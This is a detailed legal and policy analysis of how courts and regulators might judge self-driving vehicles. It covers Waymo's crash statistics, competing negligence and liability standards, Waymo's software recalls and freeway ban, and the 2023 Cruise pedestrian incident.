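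The most useful principle for weaknesses that nobody has thought of is that a vehicle should recognise its own limits. This works only if the vehicle can detect when it is near a limit, which some respondents doubted. Restricting the operating domain helps when a weakness depends on the place or the weather, such as trouble with snow. It helps less when the weakness involves children, who are on almost every street, so the minister might do better to require a precaution such as slowing down near parked vans.

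The minister could also set a minimum for each behaviour, so that fast reactions could not compensate for poor prediction. That would fit the way negligence law treats below-average judgment. But these minimums could also keep a vehicle that would halve deaths off the road because it is slightly worse than people at making way for ambulances. For a weakness like that, it may be better to authorise the vehicle with a human on call to help it and set a deadline for a fix.

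A vehicle that did well on every principle might still be unsafe. A cautious car, for example, could perform well in every test and still cause crashes because impatient drivers overtake it. The department believes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer, but nobody can confirm this until enough of them are in use. The Act requires the minister to report every year on how the vehicles perform. Collision rates would be useful in that report if they were shown separately for cyclists, pedestrians and people in cars, and for different kinds of road.

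## Waymo's crash record and the proposal to judge AI by accident rates

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. These taxis crash much less often than cars with human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles for a similar comparison. Two law professors would have courts give great weight to such a record. Mihailis Diamantis would use it to decide whether an AI was negligent, and Ryan Abbott would use it to decide whether negligence or strict liability applies.

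### Counting comparable crashes

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, released an independent study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Comparing raw crash counts would be misleading. In those years, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police.

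The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from several companies. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases where a human was driving and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. For each one, they read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. This test was only about whether to call the police, not whether anyone drove carelessly. A crash that set off an airbag always counted. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

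They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes and counted every maybe as a yes. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human.

This judgment is subjective, and many of the accounts were vague or partly blacked out. As a check, the researchers looked at police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. That is doubtful, because 16% of the 577 crashes they left out is about 92, which is a large number to have missed. But even if 16% of the driverless Waymo crashes they left out belonged in the count, the company's rate would rise only to about 2.3 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 4.06.

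### Results by city and type of crash

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. They had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81% below the human rate of 1.49. The results varied by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
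| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. One crash fewer would have put the observed rate 48% below the human rate.

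The researchers also divided Waymo's rate by the human rate for each type of crash. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and the 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
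| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is uneven. Its cars almost never ran into the vehicle in front, as one would expect of a car that reacts quickly and is never distracted by a phone, but other drivers still ran into the back of them fairly often. The interval for crashes with cyclists is so wide that Waymo might have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

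### Who and what the comparison leaves out

Waymo did not yet run driverless cars on freeways, so the researchers left freeway driving out of the human data, and the results don't apply to freeways. On other streets, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which may mean that Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets.

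The human crash rate also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, whom a careful-driver benchmark such as Britain's would exclude. Teoh and colleagues accept that a fleet isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter comparison that Waymo also uses, with an imaginary driver who is always alert and watching the road. But nobody knows how many miles real people drive that attentively, so nobody can calculate their crash rate when they do.

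Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 had nobody in them. An empty car has no occupants to injure, and 25 of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car was carrying someone. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it makes the driving look better than it was. The benefit would shrink if empty robotaxis added a lot of traffic.

Newer figures address some of these doubts. In September 2026 Waymo published results for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, including Atlanta, through the end of June. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

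The company's cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. In Austin, they had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. These figures cover only injury crashes, not all police-reportable ones, so they don't directly update the IIHS results, but the worrying figures for cyclists and Austin now look like chance results from small samples. Empty cars can't explain the whole advantage either, because a Waymo car's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer.

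Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can check them. The figures still exclude freeways, and Waymo states that they are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, which is what a court has to decide.

### The combined-rate standard

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes a way to determine negligence from a crash rate. Under its combined-rate standard, an AI is negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, doing the same type of activity. If it causes injury less often, it is not negligent and the company behind it owes nothing.

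He includes both groups because he thinks each is a poor benchmark alone. Human performance is too low a standard, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks, and many fields have too few AI systems to compare with one another. He also rejects strict liability for every injury because he thinks it would slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage.

Diamantis claims three advantages for the standard: it supplies a baseline even when few similar AIs exist, it encourages companies to release every AI that makes people safer overall, and no others, and it rises over time as AIs improve and do more of the work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) places such a standard between negligence and strict liability, and adds that it spares the court from investigating how an AI works, which can be impossible to find out.

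Let h be the human crash rate, a the AI's rate and s the AI's share of all the miles driven. Then

combined rate = s × a + (1 − s) × h.

In the IIHS data, Waymo drove only about one mile in 4,400, so the combined rate was 4.06, the same as the human rate to two decimal places. Waymo passes easily. Now suppose robotaxis as safe as Waymo's drove half of all the miles. The combined rate would be 0.5 × 1.28 + 0.5 × 4.06 = 2.67. A rival system with 3.0 crashes per million miles would pass today and fail then, without driving any worse. (If its own miles were too few to matter, it would start to fail when the safer robotaxis reached about 38% of the miles.)

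The rising standard puts pressure on the rival to improve, which is the third advantage, but it weakens the second. When the combined rate is 2.67, a rival at 3.0 still prevents about one crash per million miles if it replaces human drivers at 4.06. It adds crashes only if it takes passengers from the safer robotaxis. Under the standard, the rival would be negligent in both cases. The standard encourages exactly the right releases only if each new system replaces a typical mixture of human and AI driving.

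When only one AI is on the road, including it in the baseline doesn't change whether it is above or below that baseline, because the average of its crash rate and people's always lies between the two. But if people stopped driving and two systems shared the roads equally, one with 1.0 crashes per million miles and the other with 1.2, the average would be 1.1. The company whose system had the higher rate would be liable for every accident that system caused, even though the system would be more than three times as safe as today's drivers.

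The standard is also all or nothing. With a combined rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a company whose cars had 4.0 would pay for none of their crashes, while one whose cars had 4.1 would pay for all the crashes they caused. Waymo could have had three times as many crashes in the study and still passed. Liability would therefore give Waymo little reason to fix a particular fault, although pressure from regulators and nervous passengers might.

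### Choosing the area, the crashes and the baseline

Waymo's crash rate would have been well below the combined rate for all four cities but above the rate for Austin alone, at 3.60 against 3.48. If a court looked only at Austin, the company would have been negligent based on two crashes. Diamantis wants to compare actors doing the same type of activity, but that could mean driving in America, driving in Austin or passing cyclists in Austin. A court would have had to settle a similar question about the photographer's assistant and the mole, though in that case it could at least have looked at what went wrong.

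San Francisco is a more troubling example because small numbers don't explain the gap between the estimates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The researchers used a wide urban area that includes Oakland, but Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city. Waymo also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and riskier, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Adding unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of streets.

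Both baselines are defensible, and Waymo's crash rate is lower than either. But a robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would count as negligent under the researchers' baseline and reasonable under Waymo's. In a lawsuit, each side would hire a statistician to defend the baseline that favored it.

The standard also depends on how often an AI causes harm, but the IIHS study counted every crash a car was in, whoever caused it. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 28 happened while its car was stopped. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10. They did not make the same judgment about the human drivers' crashes, so their data cannot be used to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers were to blame.

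Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because insurers largely base payments to injured third parties on it. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles. The reduction was 90% when the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

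### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) uses safety records for a different purpose. Abbott argues that suppliers are strictly liable for injuries their machines cause, even where a person who caused the same injury would be liable only if careless. A company that replaces human drivers with safer machines could therefore face more liability, which discourages it from switching.

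He would therefore let suppliers avoid strict liability if they can show that a machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then judge the machine's actions as it would a person's, without examining the machine's design. If the machine acted carelessly, the supplier would still pay. The rule covers only machines that work out for themselves how to do a task, as a self-driving car does when a passenger gives it only a destination.

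Waymo's record does not quite meet Abbott's condition, because it shows only that the cars are safer than the average driver, and the reasonable person is better than average. The change Abbott proposed might also matter less than he expected. As Herbosch pointed out, American courts already tend to judge harmful AI outputs by a test much like negligence.

Abbott's second, more radical step is for courts to judge people against machines once machines are safer than people and practical to use instead. A driver could then do everything humanly possible and still be liable. Abbott would not ban human driving, but people would drive at their own risk. Eventually courts would compare machines with other machines. By then, machines would do so little harm that the rule's main effect would be to make people pay for almost every accident they caused.

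Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that English law does not require people to use an AI tool, or follow its results, merely because it is right more often than they are. The argument is about tools that analyse information for a human, such as medical diagnostic aids, but it is also an objection to Abbott's reasoning, which likewise moves from a good record to a new standard of care.

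Uneven ability makes his second step harder to apply. The delivery van's AI agent can usually stop in time for a fallen cyclist whom a careful human would hit. If the agent sets the standard, that human is liable for having ordinary reflexes. But the same agent drove past an ice-cream van outside a school without slowing down. Taken literally, the "reasonable computer" standard would also excuse a person who did that. A court could avoid this by setting the standard for each task by whichever of the human and the machine is better at it, but then neither could always meet the standard.

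### A good average and an obvious mistake

Suppose the company that runs the delivery vans has half as many collisions per mile as other drivers, but one of its vans hits the child near the ice-cream van, whom a careful human would have avoided. Under Abbott's first step, the court would look at what the van did, find that careless and make the company pay, whereas under the combined-rate standard the company would owe the child nothing.

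Diamantis accepts this result. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asked him about a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone, and he answered that there would be no liability if the AI caused fewer accidents than the current baseline.

Courts do not excuse a person's careless act because of a good record. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee cannot defend herself by pointing to 2,000 successful operations, and a court would not have let Cavallino rely on his 31 years as a truck driver. A good record may still help show that an accident was not the defendant's fault.

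The argument for using averages is that they measure how many people get hurt. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes and 14 injury crashes. At the human rate, they would have had about 203 and 74. Nobody can identify the people spared by the roughly 60 injury crashes that didn't happen, so a court will hear from the injured child but never from them. If lawsuits over odd failures kept robotaxis off the road, more people would be hurt. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled this trade-off and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

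That is a good argument for allowing the cars on the road but a weaker one for leaving the child without compensation, because a company can operate the cars and still compensate the people they injure. If Waymo had paid $100,000 for each of the 10 crashes in which its car may have been the main contributor, it would have paid $1 million, or two cents a mile. A single catastrophic injury could cost far more, and a $10 million award would add another 20 cents a mile. Passengers might notice that increase, but it probably wouldn't put a taxi company with cars as safe as Waymo's out of business.

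Diamantis's argument is stronger when nobody can tell whether the AI's behaviour was careless, because comparing accident rates gives the court a basis for its decision. But when the mistake is obvious, a court may not need to understand the software. American courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, if such accidents do not normally happen without carelessness. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that this doctrine, called *res ipsa loquitur*, was useful in lawsuits over Toyota vehicles that suddenly accelerated on their own.

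The combined-rate standard could also reveal the van's weakness if the court compared rates for driving past schools instead of all driving. A robotaxi fleet's trouble with floodwater or closed freeway lanes might show up this way too. But the narrower the activity, the fewer crashes there are to count. Three crashes would have made Waymo fail a comparison limited to cyclists on the IIHS figures, although it would have passed easily on its later figures.

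### Rare harms and missing data

Deaths are too rare to compare reliably even across a whole fleet. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same record. By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than five times as far, and it still considers that too few miles to compare deaths separately.

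An AI could therefore pass a test based on the number of accidents while causing more of the worst ones. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a version of Diamantis's test that compares "harm" instead of the number of injuries, which would let a court count a death more heavily than a bruise. The court would have to put a value on each, and a few deaths could change the result. Serious injuries are more common than deaths and usually happen in the same kinds of crashes, so Waymo's 95% reduction makes a hidden excess of deaths unlikely. Establishing that took far more than 50 million miles of driving, and a new company would have no such record when its first victim sued.

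Some companies would have no usable record. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless cars, but it did not publish enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a rate. If a claimant has to prove that an AI is worse than the baseline, a company could protect itself by keeping its mileage secret. A court could presume that a company that won't disclose its mileage has failed the test.

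The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wants federal regulators to collect mileage data every month. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale", but considers the present system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash report will become impractical as the fleets grow.

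Driving is one of the easiest activities to measure, and Diamantis notes that American states already collect much of the accident data his standard needs. To apply the standard to the photographer's assistant, a court would need to know how often people put the wrong date in a letter or miss a repair clause in a lease, and how many letters and leases they handle without a mistake, but nobody keeps those figures.

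## Waymo robotaxis in closed freeway lanes, floodwater and near school buses

A car with a low crash rate may still be bad at particular driving tasks. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway lanes closed for construction. Much of the detail comes from Waymo's recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so it could carry out these recalls by changing the software or limiting where the cars drove.

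### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm, the sign that swings out from its side. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this was the first known result of a fault in a software update.

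Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. The update, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car stopped for a school bus could now determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, which already had the fix.

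A software update can make a robotaxi better at predicting what other drivers will do but worse at waiting for school buses, which doesn't usually happen to people as they improve. Tests of the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one, and a careful developer would repeat them after every update.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's update had failed to fix the problem. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

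### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Its sensors had worked, but it was wrong to keep going.

The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restriction served as a temporary remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one.

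The restriction works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. Later in May, Waymo cars ran into flash-flood water in Atlanta. One had to be recovered, and the company paused service there, as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more Waymo cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

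According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to install software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, which may be when passengers could use the freeways again.

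The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

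On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The cars did this despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

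Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a fix at the end of the month, so the cars had to stay off freeways.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. One of its cars had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A person would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo had finished installing a fix on 6 November.

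### What 10,000 construction zones a day can show

Waymo says that none of the incidents in closed freeway lanes involved a collision or an injury. In May it said that its cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times between 11 April and 18 May, so the 13 known failures amount to about one in every 29,000 drives through a construction zone.

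However, the 10,000 includes construction zones on ordinary streets, and Waymo had restricted its freeway driving for part of that period. The failure rate for closed freeway lanes alone must have been higher, perhaps much higher.

The failures were also concentrated, with 12 of the 13 on just two days, as one might expect of cars running the same software.

Waymo reported 13 incidents in 38 days before the fix and 11 in 40 days after it. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown and its freeway mileage may have changed, but it gives little sign that the fix solved the problem. Waymo points to its low overall crash rate, but its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

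### The Computer Driver

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want courts to judge a car's driving directly. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a new legal category, the "computer driver". Anyone hurt by the software's negligent driving could then sue the manufacturer for negligence.

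Widen and Koopman (2024) offer wording for such a law in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*. They describe the Computer Driver as a legal fiction, meaning that a court would treat the software as a driver although it is not a person. The Computer Driver would be negligent if it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have taken in similar circumstances.

A court would therefore ask what the car did, what an attentive, sober person would have done in its place, and whether the difference caused the injury. It would not have to examine the training data or decide whether the manufacturer had tested the car properly. The manufacturer could still argue that the victim was partly to blame. The proposed law also has rules for when a computer hands control to a person.

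Victims could still sue under product liability law, but Koopman and Widen think negligence is quicker and cheaper for an ordinary crash, such as one where the car ran a red light. Their proposal would also preserve the American system, in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If the law treated driving software only as equipment, the states could lose control over who pays when it drives badly.

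The Computer Driver test would apply from the car's first day on the road, unlike Abbott's similar proposal, which depends on the machine's safety record.

Uneven ability is less of a problem under this test than under an accident-rate test, because good driving elsewhere doesn't excuse a bad decision. But this test requires no more than human care, so the delivery van that hit the fallen cyclist would pass, although it might fail under the superior-skill rule.

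### Six criteria instead of one

Koopman and Widen also object to regulators and companies judging automated vehicles mainly by net risk, the total harm they cause compared with human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, set out six criteria that a vehicle should meet at the same time:

1. It is at least as safe overall as human drivers in similar conditions and with similar safety equipment.
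2. It does not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged people.
3. It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent for a human, and it is good at defensive driving.
4. It conforms to the industry's own safety standards.
5. It meets regulators' requirements for each behaviour, not just for its driving as a whole.
6. Its maker deals with ethical concerns, such as where it tests unproven cars and whether it blames human supervisors for failures they could not realistically prevent.

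The second criterion reflects an objection to averages that respondents in Britain also raised. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle may be unacceptable if it saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians.

Koopman and Widen include road workers among the vulnerable groups. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and benefit from the ride, but workers in a closed lane have no say in which cars drive past them. The Waymo incidents don't prove that risk has shifted onto road workers, though. Testing that would require comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes per mile driven. The DMV cited repeated incursions as its reason for acting, not a comparison with human drivers.

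The first criterion requires a fair comparison. Suppose automated vehicles have 10% fewer fatal crashes than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. The driving software could be making them less safe without the overall crash rate showing it. Waymo's insurance claims suggest that this difference in equipment explains little of Waymo's safety advantage.

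Avoiding negligence is not enough either. In another of their examples, other drivers run into the back of a fleet's robotaxis twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake unexpectedly. The law might blame the other driver every time, but the robotaxis would still add to the number of crashes. Koopman and Widen would therefore count total crashes as well as those that are the robotaxi's fault.

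The criteria are demanding, and the second could keep a vehicle off the road even if the vehicle would save many lives. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding shifts in risk may reduce the benefit of the technology. Most of the criteria suit a regulator better than a court, which has to decide who pays for one injury.

### A closed lane and a stopped bus

Under the Computer Driver test, the incidents in Phoenix are straightforward. An attentive driver who sees signs closing a ramp does not use it.

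The Bay Area incidents are less clear because the cars may have been avoiding another hazard. If a truck swerved towards a careful human driver, the driver might steer between the cones to escape, and a court should consider the truck as part of the circumstances. But a careful driver would then slow down and leave the closed lane as soon as it was safe, and would not enter it to avoid something minor. Waymo said in its filing that the cars gave other hazards inappropriate priority.

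A driver waiting for a school bus with flashing lights would not think that the bus driver wanted to get past. Driving on would also break the law, and many American courts automatically treat an unexcused traffic violation as negligence.

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing a bus. That reduces the danger, since a car with the delivery van's brakes and half-second reactions could stop from 5 miles an hour in about a metre and a half. But human drivers must wait for school buses however quick their reflexes are. Koopman and Widen think a manufacturer that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it rather than let its cars break it.

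Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. If Waymo's cars did so less often, they might do well under an accident-rate test, but the lower rate would not excuse them under the Computer Driver test.

The flooded road is a harder case, because careful people sometimes misjudge how deep water is. But the car had detected that the road might be impassable, and an attentive driver who suspected that would stop.

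### Lives saved elsewhere

An obvious objection is that the Computer Driver test ignores the people an automated vehicle saves, which an accident rate takes into account.

Koopman and Widen reply that the law doesn't let people offset their mistakes in this way. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A perfect record over 40 years also doesn't excuse a driver who gets drunk and runs a red light.

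Their reply explains how the law treats people, but not why it should treat a fleet the same way. A drunk driver could have kept the good record without running the light. A developer may find it harder to separate the good driving from the bad, because the same software prevents some crashes and causes others. A better reply, which also applied to the child near the ice-cream van, is that the company can pay for its cars' mistakes and still keep them on the road.

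The objection is stronger against a ban. If Waymo's cars can't use freeways, some passengers will drive themselves and others will spend longer on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. If Waymo's cars drove much more safely than people on freeways, except around closed lanes, a ban could increase injuries. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers can't show whether they did.

### Removing one task from the operating domain

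California's order limited this downside by barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from ordinary streets. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week on such streets across its American markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

This suits an agent with uneven abilities. Waymo can keep driving on city streets, where its crash rate is low, but that low rate does not excuse its failures on freeways. Koopman and Widen point out that regulators usually act on particular defects rather than a vehicle's overall crash rate.

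The order is broader than the weakness it addresses, since most freeway lanes are open most of the time. But a narrower restriction would work only if the cars could reliably avoid closures, and Waymo had already tried to make them better at this after the April incidents.

A similar restriction would be less practical for school buses, which travel on ordinary streets. Waymo could keep its cars away from bus routes at the start and end of the school day, but that might exclude whole suburbs. A simpler precaution would be to make the car stay where it is until the red lights stop flashing, even if its software indicates that it is in the way. That could have helped in 2025, because the cars stopped or began to stop for the buses but didn't wait long enough.

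California can also keep automated vehicles out of designated areas during public safety incidents, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter anyway.

A damages claim requires an injury, so it can't address a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. If a Waymo car had entered a closed lane and a worker had jumped clear unhurt, the worker would usually have had no claim, however careless the driving was. The DMV could act on the danger alone, but its order compensates nobody and is not a finding that Waymo was negligent. A worker later injured by a car would still have to prove a case in court.

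### Failing again after a fix

If a court judges the company's own conduct, repeated failures make that conduct harder to excuse. After the first incident in Phoenix, Waymo might have argued that nobody knew about the weakness, as in *Mansfield*. By 20 April it was reviewing six incidents, so it could no longer argue that.

A failed fix does not prove that the company was careless, because even a thorough test can miss a fault. The court would need to know how many closed lanes the new software had handled in tests before Waymo returned to freeways, and what the company had decided would make it suspend freeway driving again.

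The incidents on 9 November would be the hardest to defend. Three more cars entered closed lanes that day, four days after the incident near Burlingame. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. If one of those three cars in November had hit a worker, the worker's lawyer would have asked why Waymo was still using freeways.

The Hand formula shows what the answer might depend on. Suppose that staying off freeways costs the company and its passengers $20,000 a day, and that one in every 100 incidents in a closed lane causes a $10 million injury. With 11 incidents in 40 days, the expected loss is

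(11 ÷ 40) × 0.01 × $10 million = $27,500 a day.

On these figures, continuing to use freeways would be a breach. If only one incident in 1,000 caused such an injury, the expected loss would be $2,750 a day, and the company could reasonably keep driving while it worked on a fix. Both figures ignore any extra crashes on ordinary streets. The lack of injuries so far doesn't show which risk estimate is closer to the truth, because even if the risk were one in 100, there would be about a 79% chance of seeing no such injury in 24 incidents.

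A competent driver understands that ramp signs and cones both mean the road is closed. Waymo might also argue that these were different faults, because some cars missed the signs and others drove between the cones, but as with the sideways photograph of the mole, the difference is only in how the software failed. After failures of both kinds, a careful company would test its cars on every common way of closing a lane, including a police car driving slowly across the traffic.

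Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, an injured worker could rely on evidence of how the car drove and would not need to prove any of this. Where legislatures have not adopted the proposal and the court examines the company's conduct, the worker's lawyer could use Waymo's recall filings to show what the company knew and when.

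## Two pedestrians struck by robotaxis, in 2023 and 2026

A robotaxi that hits someone may have driven well at one moment and badly a second earlier or later, so a court has to decide which moments to judge. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car hit a woman just after another car had thrown her into its path, and then dragged her along the road. In Santa Monica in 2026, a Waymo car braked sooner than a person probably would have but still hit a child near a school.

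### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was starting to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what happened next and released a redacted copy of Exponent's report (Cruise, 2024). The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

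| Time | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 before | She stops in front of the Nissan, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
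| 0.25 before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It stops, with the woman underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise said at first that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", according to Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023). The car did brake hard, but it had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her and did most of its braking afterward.

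### Whether the car could have missed her

The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her only if it had commanded braking by the time she landed. It did so about half a second later. That was faster than a person, since Exponent assumes an alert human takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected hazard. An even faster reaction might have reduced her injuries, but to miss her the car had to start responding before she landed.

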